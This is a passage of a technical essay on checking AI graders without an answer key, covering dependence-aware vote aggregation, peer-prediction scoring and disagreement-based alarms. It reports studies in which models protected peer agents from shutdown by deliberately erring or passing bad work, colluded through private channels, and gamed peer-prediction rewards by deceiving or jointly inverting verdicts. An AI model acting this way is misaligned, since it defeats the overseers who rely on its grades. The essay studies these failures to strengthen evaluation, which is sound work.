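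Asking one model many times does not replace asking a panel of graders. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight models to judge each of 250 answers ten times under three different prompts. On the part of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. A standard statistical model that treated the ten ratings as independent underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42 combinations of language model, prompt and test set. Treating repeated ratings as independent is the same mistake as treating a copying grader's agreement as accuracy, because the model largely repeats its own judgments.

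To choose between the two solutions, Zhang and Martinez assume that the judge's informedness is positive. One real model, Gemma-3-1b, came close to violating that assumption. With one of the prompts, it accepted 79% of wrong answers on the balanced set and had an informedness of only 0.09.

### A model of votes that depend on each other

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, replace the assumption of independence with a model that physicists use for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. Each judge votes 1 or 0. Given the correct label, the probability of a set of votes J₁, J₂, … is proportional to

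exp( Σ h_k J_k + Σ W_kl J_k J_l ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of judges. The number h_k sets how readily judge k votes 1, and it depends on the correct label. The coupling W_kl describes how two judges' votes go together. Whenever both vote 1, it multiplies the probability of that combination by e to the power W_kl, before rescaling. A positive coupling makes joint votes of 1 more common and a negative coupling makes them rarer. If every coupling is zero, the judges are conditionally independent, as in the Dawid–Skene model. The judges do not have to see each other's votes, since shared training data can produce the same statistical pattern.

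Balasubramanian and colleagues illustrate the effect with three judges and two equally common labels. Judges 1 and 3 have a coupling of 4.46, so when both vote 1, the model multiplies the weight of that combination of votes by about 86. Judges 2 and 3 have a coupling of −4.82, so when both vote 1, the model divides the weight by about 125. Judges 1 and 2 have a coupling of −2.75. Individually, the judges behave as follows.

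| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Votes 1 when the correct label is 1 | 28.0% | 38.3% | 25.5% |
| Votes 1 when the correct label is 0 | 91.5% | 2.8% | 98.0% |
| Informedness | −0.63 | 0.36 | −0.72 |

Suppose the votes on an item are 0, 1, 1. An evaluator who knows all six percentages and assumes independence multiplies them:

- If the label is 1: 0.720 × 0.383 × 0.255 = 0.0702
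- If the label is 0: 0.085 × 0.028 × 0.980 = 0.0023

The evaluator assigns a probability of 96.8% to the label being 1. Under the true model, the votes 0, 1, 1 have a probability of 0.0002 if the label is 1 and 0.0048 if it is 0, so the probability that the label is 1 is only 3.8%. The evaluator errs because judges 2 and 3 almost never both vote 1. When the label is 1, multiplying their separate rates makes the combination look more than 300 times as likely as it is.

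The reversal is rare, since the votes 0, 1, 1 occur on about 2.5 items in a thousand. Across all eight vote combinations, the evaluator who assumes independence gets 83.8% of items right, compared with 86.2% for one who knows the couplings.

Two of the three judges are also far below chance, so both the sum rule and the count rule would select the mirror solution. Without an answer key, this would be a bigger problem than the couplings. The evaluator also couldn't learn the couplings from the votes, because the model has ten unknowns and three judges' votes give only seven independent shares. The example therefore shows how dependence affects an evaluator who already has the right error rates.

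Adding more judges might be expected to solve the problem, but Theorem 2 of the paper proves that it need not. In the cases it covers, every judge is better than chance on both labels, and an evaluator who uses the couplings makes a vanishing share of errors as the panel grows. The error rate of an evaluator who assumes independence instead approaches

π(1 − p),

where π is the share of items whose correct label is 1, and 1 − p is the share of those items on which most of the panel goes wrong together.

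For instance, suppose a panel of judges checks code for flaws. On 80% of flawed items, 90% of the judges object, but on the other 20% the judges share a blind spot and only 10% object. Each judge then catches 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of the flawed items. On sound code, each judge objects 25% of the time. In a very large panel, the share of judges who object is therefore close to 90% or 10% for flawed code and 25% for sound code. An evaluator who assumes the judges err independently expects about 74% of them to object to a flaw, so when only 10% object, the evaluator passes the item because 10% is closer to the rate for sound code. If half the code is flawed, this error affects 10% of all items, and adding more judges does not reduce it. An evaluator who knew these rates and the blind spot would correctly call the items flawed, because 10% is too few objections for sound code.

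That last inference depends heavily on the model. Without labels, the evaluator sees three clusters of items, at 10%, 25% and 90%, and must work out which two belong together. The theorem's equations make the two clusters for flawed code symmetrical around one half, so they must be those at 10% and 90%. Real blind spots need not be symmetrical. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator knows the true parameters. Balasubramanian and colleagues leave it to future work to show that their estimation procedure has the same advantage.

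Tests of the procedure used six judges: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1. The judges decided whether a passage answers a question, whether an online comment is toxic and whether a news summary is accurate. Each method learned from votes on 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items, and the table gives its average accuracy over 20 trials.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, same couplings for both labels | Ising, separate couplings for each label |
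|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

With no adversary in the panel, the most flexible model beats the weighted vote by seven or eight percentage points on every task. Kohli found smaller gains from every stable method of combining votes, although the tasks and judges differ. With separate couplings for each label, the method needs at least five judges, because five give 31 unknowns and 31 independent shares, and a smaller panel gives fewer equations than unknowns.

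Modeling the dependence between judges more accurately does not help the evaluator choose between the two solutions, because swapping the labels, along with their couplings, leaves the probability of every set of votes unchanged. If one judge inverts its votes, the votes still follow an Ising model, with the signs of that judge's couplings reversed. The model therefore fits the panel's votes equally well whether or not some judges invert theirs.

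### Favouring another agent

Coordination experiments in 2026 tested for favouritism, imitation and joint self-interest. They did not measure how often a language model reports the opposite of its own verdict, the behaviour that leads directly to the mirror solution.

The study closest to grading is *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models protect each other. The researchers told a model about its past dealings with another AI agent, then gave it a task that could lead to that agent's shutdown. They never told the model to protect the agent, but all eight models tested sometimes did, in some cases by deliberately introducing errors into their responses. The highest rate, 99%, is the maximum over several kinds of behaviour, including copying the other agent's files to safety, and not a rate of inflated grades. Fortune's *AI models will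 secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) concluded that an AI manager may not assess other agents accurately if a poor review could get them shut down.

A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, describes the two grading tasks. In one, a model reads a year of another agent's financial results and gives a grade from A to C. The results show steady losses, so the company's rules require a C, which triggers a shutdown. In the other, the model scores 20 of the agent's outputs against a benchmark, and the agent will be retired if its score falls below a threshold. The researchers chose outputs that should fail. They also varied the agent's record of cooperation with the grader, using trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 and 2.1 out of 10.

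The replication ran five models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and trust level. The models favoured the other agent in their evaluations at every trust level, and more so when trust was high. Shared mistakes cannot easily explain that difference, because the work was equally bad whatever the agent's record. The size of the effect was less consistent, with results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 within ten percentage points of the original but some for Gemini 3 Flash more than 20 points away. In four models, the effect was about as strong when the subject was a human employee who might be fired, so it does not seem to come from a special loyalty among AI systems.

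This looks like leniency, but the experiments can't rule out inversion. All the work in the grading tasks deserved to fail, so they measured accuracy on only one of the two labels, and an inverting grader would also have passed bad work. Distinguishing the two would require adding work that deserved to pass, which a lenient grader would pass and an inverting grader would fail.

Leniency is much less likely than inversion to lead to the mirror solution. If a grader with informedness J changes a share s of its fail verdicts to passes, regardless of whether they were right, its informedness becomes (1 − s)J, which shrinks towards zero but never changes sign. Leniency that applies only to bad work can push informedness below zero, but not far. Grader A from the thousand-item example passes 90% of good items, so its informedness would fall only to −0.1 even if it passed every bad item.

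However, shared leniency among graders can make an evaluation far too optimistic. Suppose three graders, when grading honestly, are each right on 80% of good items and 80% of bad ones, and their errors are independent. Half of 1,000 items come from an agent that all three protect by passing everything it produces, and they grade the rest honestly. Half of each agent's items deserve to pass.

| | True value | Dawid–Skene estimate |
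|---|---:|---:|
| Share of items that deserve to pass | 50% | 72% |
| Each grader's accuracy on good items | 90% | 96% |
| Each grader's accuracy on bad items | 40% | 77% |
| Bad items among the 630 that all three pass | 252 | about 3 |

All three graders are above chance and the model fits the votes perfectly, so neither the tie-breaking assumption nor a test of fit reveals the error. Comparing pass rates by agent would show that nothing from the protected agent fails, and hiding the agent's identity from the graders might prevent the problem.

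### Following other agents

Graders may also change their verdicts because of what other agents have said. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tested this with 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. A model answered a question, read six responses attributed to named people, and answered again. The responses all supported the correct answer, all supported the same wrong answer, or were evenly split. Judges then rated the second answer twice, once with the six responses visible and once without. They never saw other judges' ratings, so the experiment does not show how panel members would be affected by seeing each other's ratings.

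The answering models often copied the other responses they saw. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, a classifier estimated the probability that an answer endorsed the chosen wrong claim. The average was 14.2% when the model saw no other responses. Six wrong responses raised it to 32.6%, while six correct ones lowered it only to 9.0%.

The judges reacted differently to the same material. On TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B tended to give higher ratings when the visible responses were all correct and lower ones when they were all wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B barely changed. The reverse reaction might be a contrast effect, in which an answer looks better beside bad ones, but it is not inversion. With no reference answer, the four open-weight judges still rated known correct answers well above known wrong ones, at 3.91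 against 2.32 out of 5.

For an evaluator without an answer key, showing all the judges the same discussion adds a new source of dependence between their errors. The errors will be positively correlated if the judges react alike and negatively correlated if they react in opposite ways. Judges who rate each answer before seeing any discussion avoid both effects.

### Forming a coalition

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models form coalitions when they can talk privately. Teams of agents scheduled meetings, assigned software tasks or arranged hospital transfers to maximise the whole team's reward. The researchers gave two members a private channel and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public one. Their main measure, coalition advantage, is how much more reward the other agents missed, on average, than the pair did.

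| Result compared with teams without a private channel | No instruction to collude | Told to maximise the pair's joint reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose messages scored at least one point higher for collusion, on a scale of 0 to 5 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The figure of 11 out of 19 models is weak evidence of spontaneous collusion. If the private channel had no effect, each model's advantage would be about equally likely to rise or fall, and 11 or more would rise in roughly one such experiment in three. The evidence that models collude when told to is much stronger, because 15 or more would rise by chance in only about one experiment in a hundred. Even when told to collude, agents sometimes planned in their messages to do so but then chose ordinary actions.

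None of these tasks involved grading, so the results do not show inversion, leniency or copied verdicts. They do suggest that most of these models would follow an instruction to put a coalition's interests first, as colluding graders would have to. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims each significantly reduced collusion. Auditing messages would do less against inverting graders, because they don't need to exchange any.

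## Rewarding graders for predicting one another

Peer prediction tries to change how graders behave, whereas the methods so far only try to work out which graders are accurate. The evaluator scores each grader by how well its reports predict those of other graders. The score then determines the grader's payment or, for an AI model, its reward in training. This is meant to lead a grader who wants a high score to report its real verdict, even when there is no answer key to check it against.

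Economists state this aim in terms of equilibrium. A grader's strategy is a rule for what to report given its private verdict. A set of strategies, one for each grader, is an equilibrium if no grader can raise its expected score by changing only its own strategy, and a strict equilibrium if any such change would lower that grader's expected score. Peer prediction can make honest reporting by every grader a strict equilibrium, but the same scoring rule usually has other equilibria, including one in which every grader inverts its verdict.

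### Paying for agreement

Suppose half the items deserve to pass. Graders A and B err independently, and each correctly judges 80% of the items that deserve to pass and 80% of those that don't. The evaluator gives each grader one point whenever their verdicts agree. If both are honest, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of items. If only one inverts its verdicts, they agree on the 32% of items where their honest verdicts would have differed. If both invert their verdicts, they agree on 68% again.

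The table gives A's average score per item. B's score is the same.

| | B is honest | B inverts | B passes everything |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A is honest | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| A inverts | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| A passes everything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A grader that lies alone loses more than half of its score, but two graders that lie together lose nothing. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, and so is both graders reversing their verdicts. Passing everything is also an equilibrium, and it earns the highest score even though the evaluator learns nothing from it.

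*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) describes a remedy from earlier work for the last problem. The evaluator takes the rate at which A and B agree on the same item and subtracts the rate at which A's verdict on one item agrees with B's verdict on a different item. Two graders who pass everything then score 1 − 1 = 0. Two honest graders score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18, a lone inverter scores −0.18, and two inverters also score 0.18.

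The adjusted score is twice the covariance of the two graders' verdicts, which changes sign if one grader inverts its verdicts but stays the same if both do. The adjustment removes the reward for uninformative agreement but still rewards graders who both invert their verdicts.

### Betting on the other grader's verdict

Rewarding simple agreement has another fault when one label is common. Suppose 90% of items deserve to pass and the graders are as accurate as before. Most fail judgments would then be mistakes, so a grader who privately judges an item a fail should still expect a 62% chance that an honest partner will pass it. Rewarding agreement would encourage that grader to report a pass.

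The original peer-prediction scheme, by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, avoids this by treating each report as a prediction about the partner's report. To convert reports into predictions, the evaluator must know how the graders' honest verdicts are related. A report of "fail" becomes a prediction that the partner will pass the item with probability 62%, and a report of "pass" becomes a prediction of 78%. The evaluator scores the prediction with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best on average by giving the true probability. One such rule uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If the partner is honest, the true probability for a grader who has judged the item a fail is 62%, so that grader does best by reporting "fail".

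Honest reporting is now a strict equilibrium, but it still does not earn the highest score. Under the logarithmic rule, honest graders average −0.56 per item, while graders who pass everything average −0.24.

Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, show that when there are only two possible verdicts, the evaluator can usually make honesty pay strictly more than every other equilibrium, including the one where all graders reverse their verdicts. This takes a careful choice of scoring rule and a slight change to the payments. The evaluator must also know how honest verdicts are distributed, and those verdicts must be positively correlated and not split evenly between passes and fails.

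The last condition lets the evaluator penalise inversion. In the example, honest graders pass 74% of items and inverting graders pass 26%, so someone who knows the honest rate can tell them apart. If the honest rate is 50%, inverting graders also pass 50%, and the rate no longer distinguishes them. Similarly, knowing the prevalence doesn't rule out the mirror solution when the prevalence is 50%.

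### Why honesty cannot always pay more

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that if payments are calculated from the reports alone, an evaluator who does not know how honest verdicts are distributed cannot guarantee that honesty pays more than relabelling. In relabelling, all the graders agree to exchange the labels and then report faithfully under the new names. With two labels, this is joint inversion.

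The proof resembles the two-worlds argument about crowds that are half hostile. Take one possible distribution of private verdicts, and a second in which pass and fail trade places. Graders who invert in the first world send the same reports as honest graders in the second, so the scheme must pay them the same. Likewise, graders who invert in the second world earn what honest graders earn in the first. If honesty always paid strictly more than inversion, then

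honest in world 1 > inverting in world 1 = honest in world 2 > inverting in world 2 = honest in world 1.

Honest graders in the first world would have to earn more than they actually earn, which is impossible. A scheme can pay honest graders more in one world only if it pays them less in the other. When labels are balanced, as in the first example, the two worlds are the same and the payments are equal.

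The proof assumes that the graders know the distribution and the evaluator does not. The result would not apply to an evaluator who could rule out one of the two worlds. The proof also does not show that inversion earns graders a higher reward, or that they will choose it.

Kong and Schoenebeck also design a scheme that comes close to the best outcome their theorem allows. Each grader reports a verdict and a forecast of the others' verdicts. Honest reporting earns the same reward as any relabelling and strictly more than any other equilibrium in which all graders use the same strategy.

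Zheng and colleagues prove a related limit that concerns one grader at a time. Their Theorem 4.7 covers schemes that use many similar items, where each grader applies the same strategy to all of them. Suppose the evaluator considers two distributions possible, and exchanging the labels on one grader's reports turns the first into the second. Then no payment rule can make honesty a strict equilibrium under both.

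They illustrate this with a table of two participants' reports in which someone has removed the names of the first participant's reports:

| | Second participant: high | Second participant: low |
|---|---:|---:|
| First participant, report 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| First participant, report 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

To make honesty strictly best, the evaluator must be able to tell which row is "high". That is easy if the evaluator knows that honest participants tend to agree, but impossible if they might tend to disagree.

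The second possibility can occur with graders. If B has read the marking scheme backwards, B's honest verdicts agree with A's on only 32% of items. An evaluator who allows for such a grader cannot penalise every lone inverter without also penalising some honest graders. The payment scheme therefore depends on its own version of the tie-breaking assumption, that honest verdicts agree more often than they would by chance.

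Some schemes do without that assumption, but they also do not penalize a lone inverter. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) proposes one that needs only two graders and, for pass/fail verdicts, four items. Honest reporting is the best strategy whatever the other grader does, but it is strictly better only than strategies that do more than relabel the verdicts, such as by swapping pass and fail. The payment depends on the square of a determinant computed from the table of joint reports. With two labels, that determinant is the covariance, which is 0.09 if A and B are both honest and −0.09 if one of them inverts. Squaring removes the sign, so a lone inverter loses nothing.

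### Agreeing on something other than the truth

Graders can also coordinate on a rule that has little to do with quality. *Crowd & Prejudice* (Della Penna and Reid, 2012) considers workers who want the evaluator to think they are well informed, because that brings them more paid work. Some have evidence about the correct label, and all have access to a "prejudice", a shared signal that carries no information about the truth. In one of the paper's examples, teaching assistants mark exams separately and expect a reward for agreeing. If each believes that the others favour neat handwriting, each has a reason to favour it too.

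The impossibility theorem compares two situations. In the first, every worker is informed and honest, and their reports follow some pattern. In the second, every worker reports the prejudice, which happens to follow the same pattern. An algorithm that receives only the reports must treat the two situations alike, so it either accepts workers who report a prejudice or rejects workers who report the truth.

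This is a cartel with an unrelated target, except that here the payment gives workers a reason to adopt the shared target, which the cartel model takes as given. Della Penna and Reid stress that rewarding agreement can undermine the assumption that agreement indicates accuracy. Subtracting agreement across different items, as Zheng and colleagues describe, does not help if the prejudice is about something that varies from item to item, such as handwriting. Two graders who both passed the neater half would score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, nearly three times what the two honest graders earn.

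### Honesty as the natural choice

Peer-prediction researchers reply that graders must settle on one of the equilibria, and that honesty is the obvious one. Kong and Schoenebeck call the relabelling equilibria "intuitively unnatural and risky" because they require extreme coordination.

In the first example, if A thinks that B will invert with probability p, A earns an average of 0.68 − 0.36p by being honest and 0.32 + 0.36p by inverting. A therefore does better by being honest whenever p is below one half. Strangers who cannot communicate and have no reason to mislead anyone would normally put p close to zero.

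This reply is much weaker for AI graders. Copies of one model with the same instructions will usually adopt the same strategy without communicating, so each copy that inverts can expect the others to do so too. Language models have also coordinated in some experiments without being told to, although evidence that they coordinate on inversion is lacking. And because joint inversion does not reduce their reward, graders with even a small outside reason to mislead the evaluator, such as wanting a particular piece of work to pass, would gain by inverting together.

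Graders may also settle on a simpler rule instead of grading honestly. Della Penna and Reid leave open which equilibrium workers would reach, but they conjecture that when equal numbers of workers are informed and uninformed, the group is more likely to settle on the less varied of the two signals. Graders may, for example, find it easier to agree on handwriting or length than on the quality of an argument.

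Evidence from people is limited. Kong and colleagues cite an experiment in which online workers reported truthfully more often when they received flat pay than when they received peer-prediction payments. The task took little effort, so the workers hardly needed an incentive, and the researchers told them the payoffs but did not point out that honesty was an equilibrium. Still, the result suggests that people may not find the honest equilibrium from the payoffs alone.

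When training rewards a model for predicting its peers, the result depends on the starting mix of strategies. In the example, an AI grader scored against a random member of a large panel earns more by being honest if fewer than half of the others invert, and more by inverting if more than half do. Training would therefore tend to enlarge whichever group was already the majority, so peer prediction can make a panel more honest only if most of its graders are honest at the start.

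### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models that answer questions at length. The models under evaluation are the participants. A separate model, called the expert, makes the predictions, and it can be far weaker than they are. A participant s earns, for each other participant t,

log Pr(t's answer | s's answer) − log Pr(t's answer).

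The first term is the expert's log-probability for t's actual answer after reading s's answer, and the second is its log-probability for t's answer without having read s's. A participant therefore scores well if its answer helps the expert predict the others' answers. Its total score is the sum over all targets and, if there is more than one expert, over all experts. Experts receive a separate score that rewards accurate probabilities.

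The expert's prompt describes two students, Alice and Bob. It gives three earlier questions with both students' answers, then a new question with Alice's answer. The software computes the probability the expert assigns to Bob's answer, then repeats the calculation with Alice left out.

In the pass/fail example, suppose the expert expects honest graders and so gives a 68% probability to B's verdict matching A's. Using base-2 logarithms, two honest graders each earn 0.10 per item on average. If only one grader inverts its verdicts, both earn −0.30. If both invert, each earns 0.10 again.

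Theorem 1 of the paper assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how the private answers are distributed. It concludes that honesty by everyone is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives an agent a higher expected payoff. For participants, the proof uses the fact that transforming an answer cannot increase the information it shares with someone else's answer. Swapping labels doesn't reduce that information either, so the theorem allows joint inversion to give participants the same payoff as honesty. The claim about payoffs cannot hold for experts, who would do better if every participant gave the same fixed answer, because they could predict it with certainty.

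Theorem 2 drops the assumption of shared beliefs. If there are enough participants and experts, and their beliefs come from the same population, then with high probability nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by being the only one to depart from honesty. The formula requires about 720 participants and 720 experts for this guarantee to hold with 95% probability when ε is 0.1, there are four possible answers, and the two constants that measure how much beliefs vary add up to one, whereas the paper's main training experiment had four participants and one expert.

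Both theorems concern a participant who deviates alone. Qiu and colleagues state this limitation themselves and describe collusion as a problem for further research.

The training experiment used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. One copy was instructed to deceive. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. The researchers first trained a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about one-sixtieth the size of the participants.

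This training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than training on the same expert's direct ratings of the answers or on the ratings of Mistral-7B, a judge about fifty times larger than the expert. This is good evidence that a very weak model can supply a useful training signal without an answer key. But three of the four participants that generated the signal were honest. The experiment did not test whether the same training would recover accuracy with a deceptive majority, or whether it would push an honest model towards deception.

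The score measures quality better in some subjects than in others. Across models and topics, its correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

### One, two or three deceivers

Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceivers. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions, with one, two or three of them instructed to give false but convincing answers. The researchers ran the test with two experts: Mistral-7B, nearly as large as the participants, and SmolLM-360M, about one-twentieth their size. The table shows which kind of answer the scores favoured.

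| Deceivers among the four | Mistral-7B, actual scores | SmolLM-360M, actual scores | SmolLM-360M, counterfactual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | honest | honest | honest |
| Two | deceptive | honest | honest |
| Three | deceptive | mixed | honest |

With Mistral-7B as the expert, the ranking reversed once deceivers made up half the panel, so participants with higher scores were more likely to be lying.

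The last two columns of the table show actual and counterfactual scores. Actual scores compare honest and deceptive participants in the same run, which is what an evaluator needs to rank them. Counterfactual scores compare one participant's score when it is honest with the score it would get for a deceptive answer if everyone else's answers stayed the same. Someone who wants to know which behavior the reward encourages needs this second comparison.

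Honesty can raise a participant's score and still leave it ranked below the deceivers, because honest and deceptive participants have different peers to predict. In a panel of one honest participant and three deceivers, the honest participant predicts three deceptive answers, while each deceiver predicts two deceptive answers and one honest one. Suppose an honest answer earns 1.2 points for predicting a deceptive one, and a deceptive answer earns 1 point for predicting another deceptive one and 2 points for predicting an honest one. The honest participant scores 3 × 1.2 = 3.6, more than the 3 it would have scored by lying. But each deceiver scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, so the evaluator ranks the honest participant last.

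Such a conflict cannot arise on average with an ideal expert, one whose probabilities all come from a single consistent distribution over pairs of answers. For that expert, the score of s for predicting t equals the score of t for predicting s, because both are the logarithm of

Pr(both answers) / (Pr(s's answer) × Pr(t's answer)).

In the numerical example, the 1.2 and the 2 would have to be equal. By the same symmetry, an ideal expert would always give equal scores to the only two participants on a panel, even if one was honest and the other was lying. In the paper's tests of such pairs, the honest participant scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on the models. Any difference between the two scores must have come from ways real language models depart from the ideal, which the theorems don't cover.

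Qiu and colleagues explain the advantage of small experts by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out the answer alone and gains little from a witness, while a weak juror has to rely on the witness. An honest witness therefore helps the weak juror more and a deceptive one does more harm, which widens the gap between the two witnesses' scores. In most of their experiments, the scores separated honest from deceptive participants better as the expert became smaller relative to the participants.

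The two experts differ in more than size, though, and Mistral-7B may simply be a poor expert for this purpose. The tests of honest and deceptive pairs also included a third expert, Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size as Mistral-7B. Each expert was tested with participants from the same six models. The honest participant scored higher on an average of 62% of questions with Mistral-7B, 70% with SmolLM-360M and 74% with Qwen2.5-7B.

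The kind of lie probably matters too. A free-form question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so participants who lie separately may give different answers, which may then be of little help in predicting each other. In another test, with three honest and three deceptive participants from three model families, small experts again separated the two groups better than large ones did. Since neither group was a majority, this result makes it less likely that the method merely rewards similarity to the majority.

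Pass/fail graders have no such variety, because each item has only one wrong answer. With four of the 80%-accurate graders from the first example and an expert that expects honesty, each grader's total score per item would be as follows.

| Inverting graders among the four | Each honest grader | Each inverting grader |
|---|---:|---:|
| One | −0.10 | −0.89 |
| Two | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Three | −0.89 | −0.10 |

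With three inverters, the honest grader would also gain by joining them, since all four would then score 0.29. Both kinds of comparison favour inversion, so the encouraging result with SmolLM-360M should not be expected to carry over to graders who invert pass/fail verdicts.

The experiment with one, two and three deceivers covered many questions but very few panels. It used one participant model and two experts, and the deceivers followed a prompt without planning together. It establishes that peer prediction can reward deception when half the panel is deceptive, but not that a small expert prevents this, particularly as its results with three deceivers were mixed. Qiu and colleagues advise choosing an expert by testing candidates on some tasks with known answers, so the method still partly depends on an answer key.

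### Scoring shared information

In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) ask a language model whether two responses appear to describe the same source, such as the same article or research paper. This is a simpler role than judging which response is better. Some pairs share a source and others do not, and the score is the model's informedness at telling the two kinds apart.

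They tested the method on translation, summaries and peer review, with about 30 kinds of response to each task, ranging from faithful to lazy or deliberately misleading. They also altered the text of the responses in four ways, including changing the capitalisation and adding strings of padding. On summaries of Reddit posts, they measured how often a pair of faithful responses scored higher than a pair with one bad response, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Under the four alterations, the rate was 71% to 76% with the new method, and 54% to 67% when the same language model was shown the source and asked to judge quality.

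None of these tests involved agents who coordinated on false content. The theoretical guarantee covers an agent who alters its own response without access to randomness shared with others. Robertson and Koyejo say they did not test agents who deliberately maximise their overlap with other responses, and that such agents could raise their scores while producing worse work.

The guarantee also does not protect against inversion, because swapping pass and fail preserves all the information in a verdict. The quantity that the score estimates is 0.18 for the two graders who are each right 80% of the time, whether neither, one or both of them invert their verdicts.

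Peer review, the task closest to grading, gave the weakest results. Faithful pairs scored higher only 54% of the time. Reviews that manipulated a paper's results averaged 0.893, compared with 0.901 for faithful AI reviews and 0.818 for reviews by human experts.

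## Alarms that use only disagreement

If two graders give different verdicts on the same item, at least one of them is wrong. Since 2024, Corrada-Emmanuel has been building alarms that rely only on this fact. Unlike the irrational-number warning and the rank test, these alarms don't assume that graders make independent errors. They also make no assumption about why graders give the verdicts they do. The evaluator sets a required accuracy and checks whether any possible answer key would let every grader meet it. If none would, at least one grader is less accurate than required.

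### Trying every possible count

*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* sets out the procedure for two labels. Suppose each grader must be right on more than half of the items that deserve to pass and more than half of those that deserve to fail. With N items, the evaluator takes these steps:

1. Pick a possible number G of items that deserve to pass.
2. List the numbers of correct verdicts that fit each grader's totals. If a grader passed R items and c of those passes were correct, it wrongly passed R − c and correctly failed (N − G) − (R − c). None of these counts can be negative, which limits c.
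3. Check whether every grader has at least one option that meets the requirement on both labels.
4. Repeat for every G from 0 to N. If no value of G works, the alarm goes off.

The paper applies this to three language models that marked 281 answers to arithmetic problems. The answers came from PaLM 2, an older Google model. Before anyone looks at the verdicts, a grader's evaluation could be any of about 3.8 million combinations of G and the two correct counts. Knowing that Mistral Large accepted 254 answers reduces the possibilities to 7,140. The last two columns of the table come from the answer key, which the alarm doesn't use.

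| Grader | Answers accepted | Answers rejected | Accuracy on correct answers | Accuracy on incorrect answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku | 135 | 146 | 77% | 57% |
| Mistral Large | 254 | 27 | 98% | 11% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 47 | 234 | 48% | 89% |

Mistral Large rejected only 27 answers, so it can be right on more than half of the incorrect answers only if there are at most 53 of them. GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 47, so by the same reasoning there can be at most 93 correct answers. Both conditions can hold only if there are at most 146 answers, but there are 281. The alarm therefore goes off for this pair, and checking against the answer key confirms that both graders fail the requirement. The other two pairs don't set it off.

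For two labels, the calculation only requires comparing pass totals. Apart from rounding, two graders can both reach an accuracy of x on both labels unless their pass totals differ by more than (1 − x)N. Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo differ by 207 answers, or 74% of the test, so even requiring 27% accuracy on each label would have set off the alarm. NTQR's *Logical Alarms for Misaligned Classifiers* runs the procedure on ten-item tests and requires more than 50%. The alarm goes off when one grader uses the first label twice and the other uses it eight times, but not when they use it twice and three times.

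In the second of those runs, the graders can meet the requirement only if between zero and three items have the first label. An evaluator who is confident that the graders meet it can therefore use those counts to estimate the label's prevalence, as NTQR suggests.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, derive similar limits for graders whose errors may depend on each other in any way. Without further assumptions, the verdicts fit every prevalence from 0% to 100%, because the graders might give good and bad items exactly the same mix of verdicts. Assuming that good items get at least as many passes as bad ones changes nothing, since that still allows them to get equally many. Minimum accuracies do help. If a grader passes a share w of items and is right on at least a share a of those that deserve to pass and b of those that deserve to fail, the prevalence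 P must satisfy

(w + b − 1)/b ≤ P ≤ w/a.

With a and b set to one half, Mistral Large's verdicts imply that at least 81% of the PaLM 2 answers are correct, and GPT-4 Turbo's imply that at most 33% are. The ranges don't overlap, so at least one of the assumed accuracies is false. Chen and colleagues likewise reject the assumptions behind a range when it is empty.

### Twenty-five comparisons of chatbots

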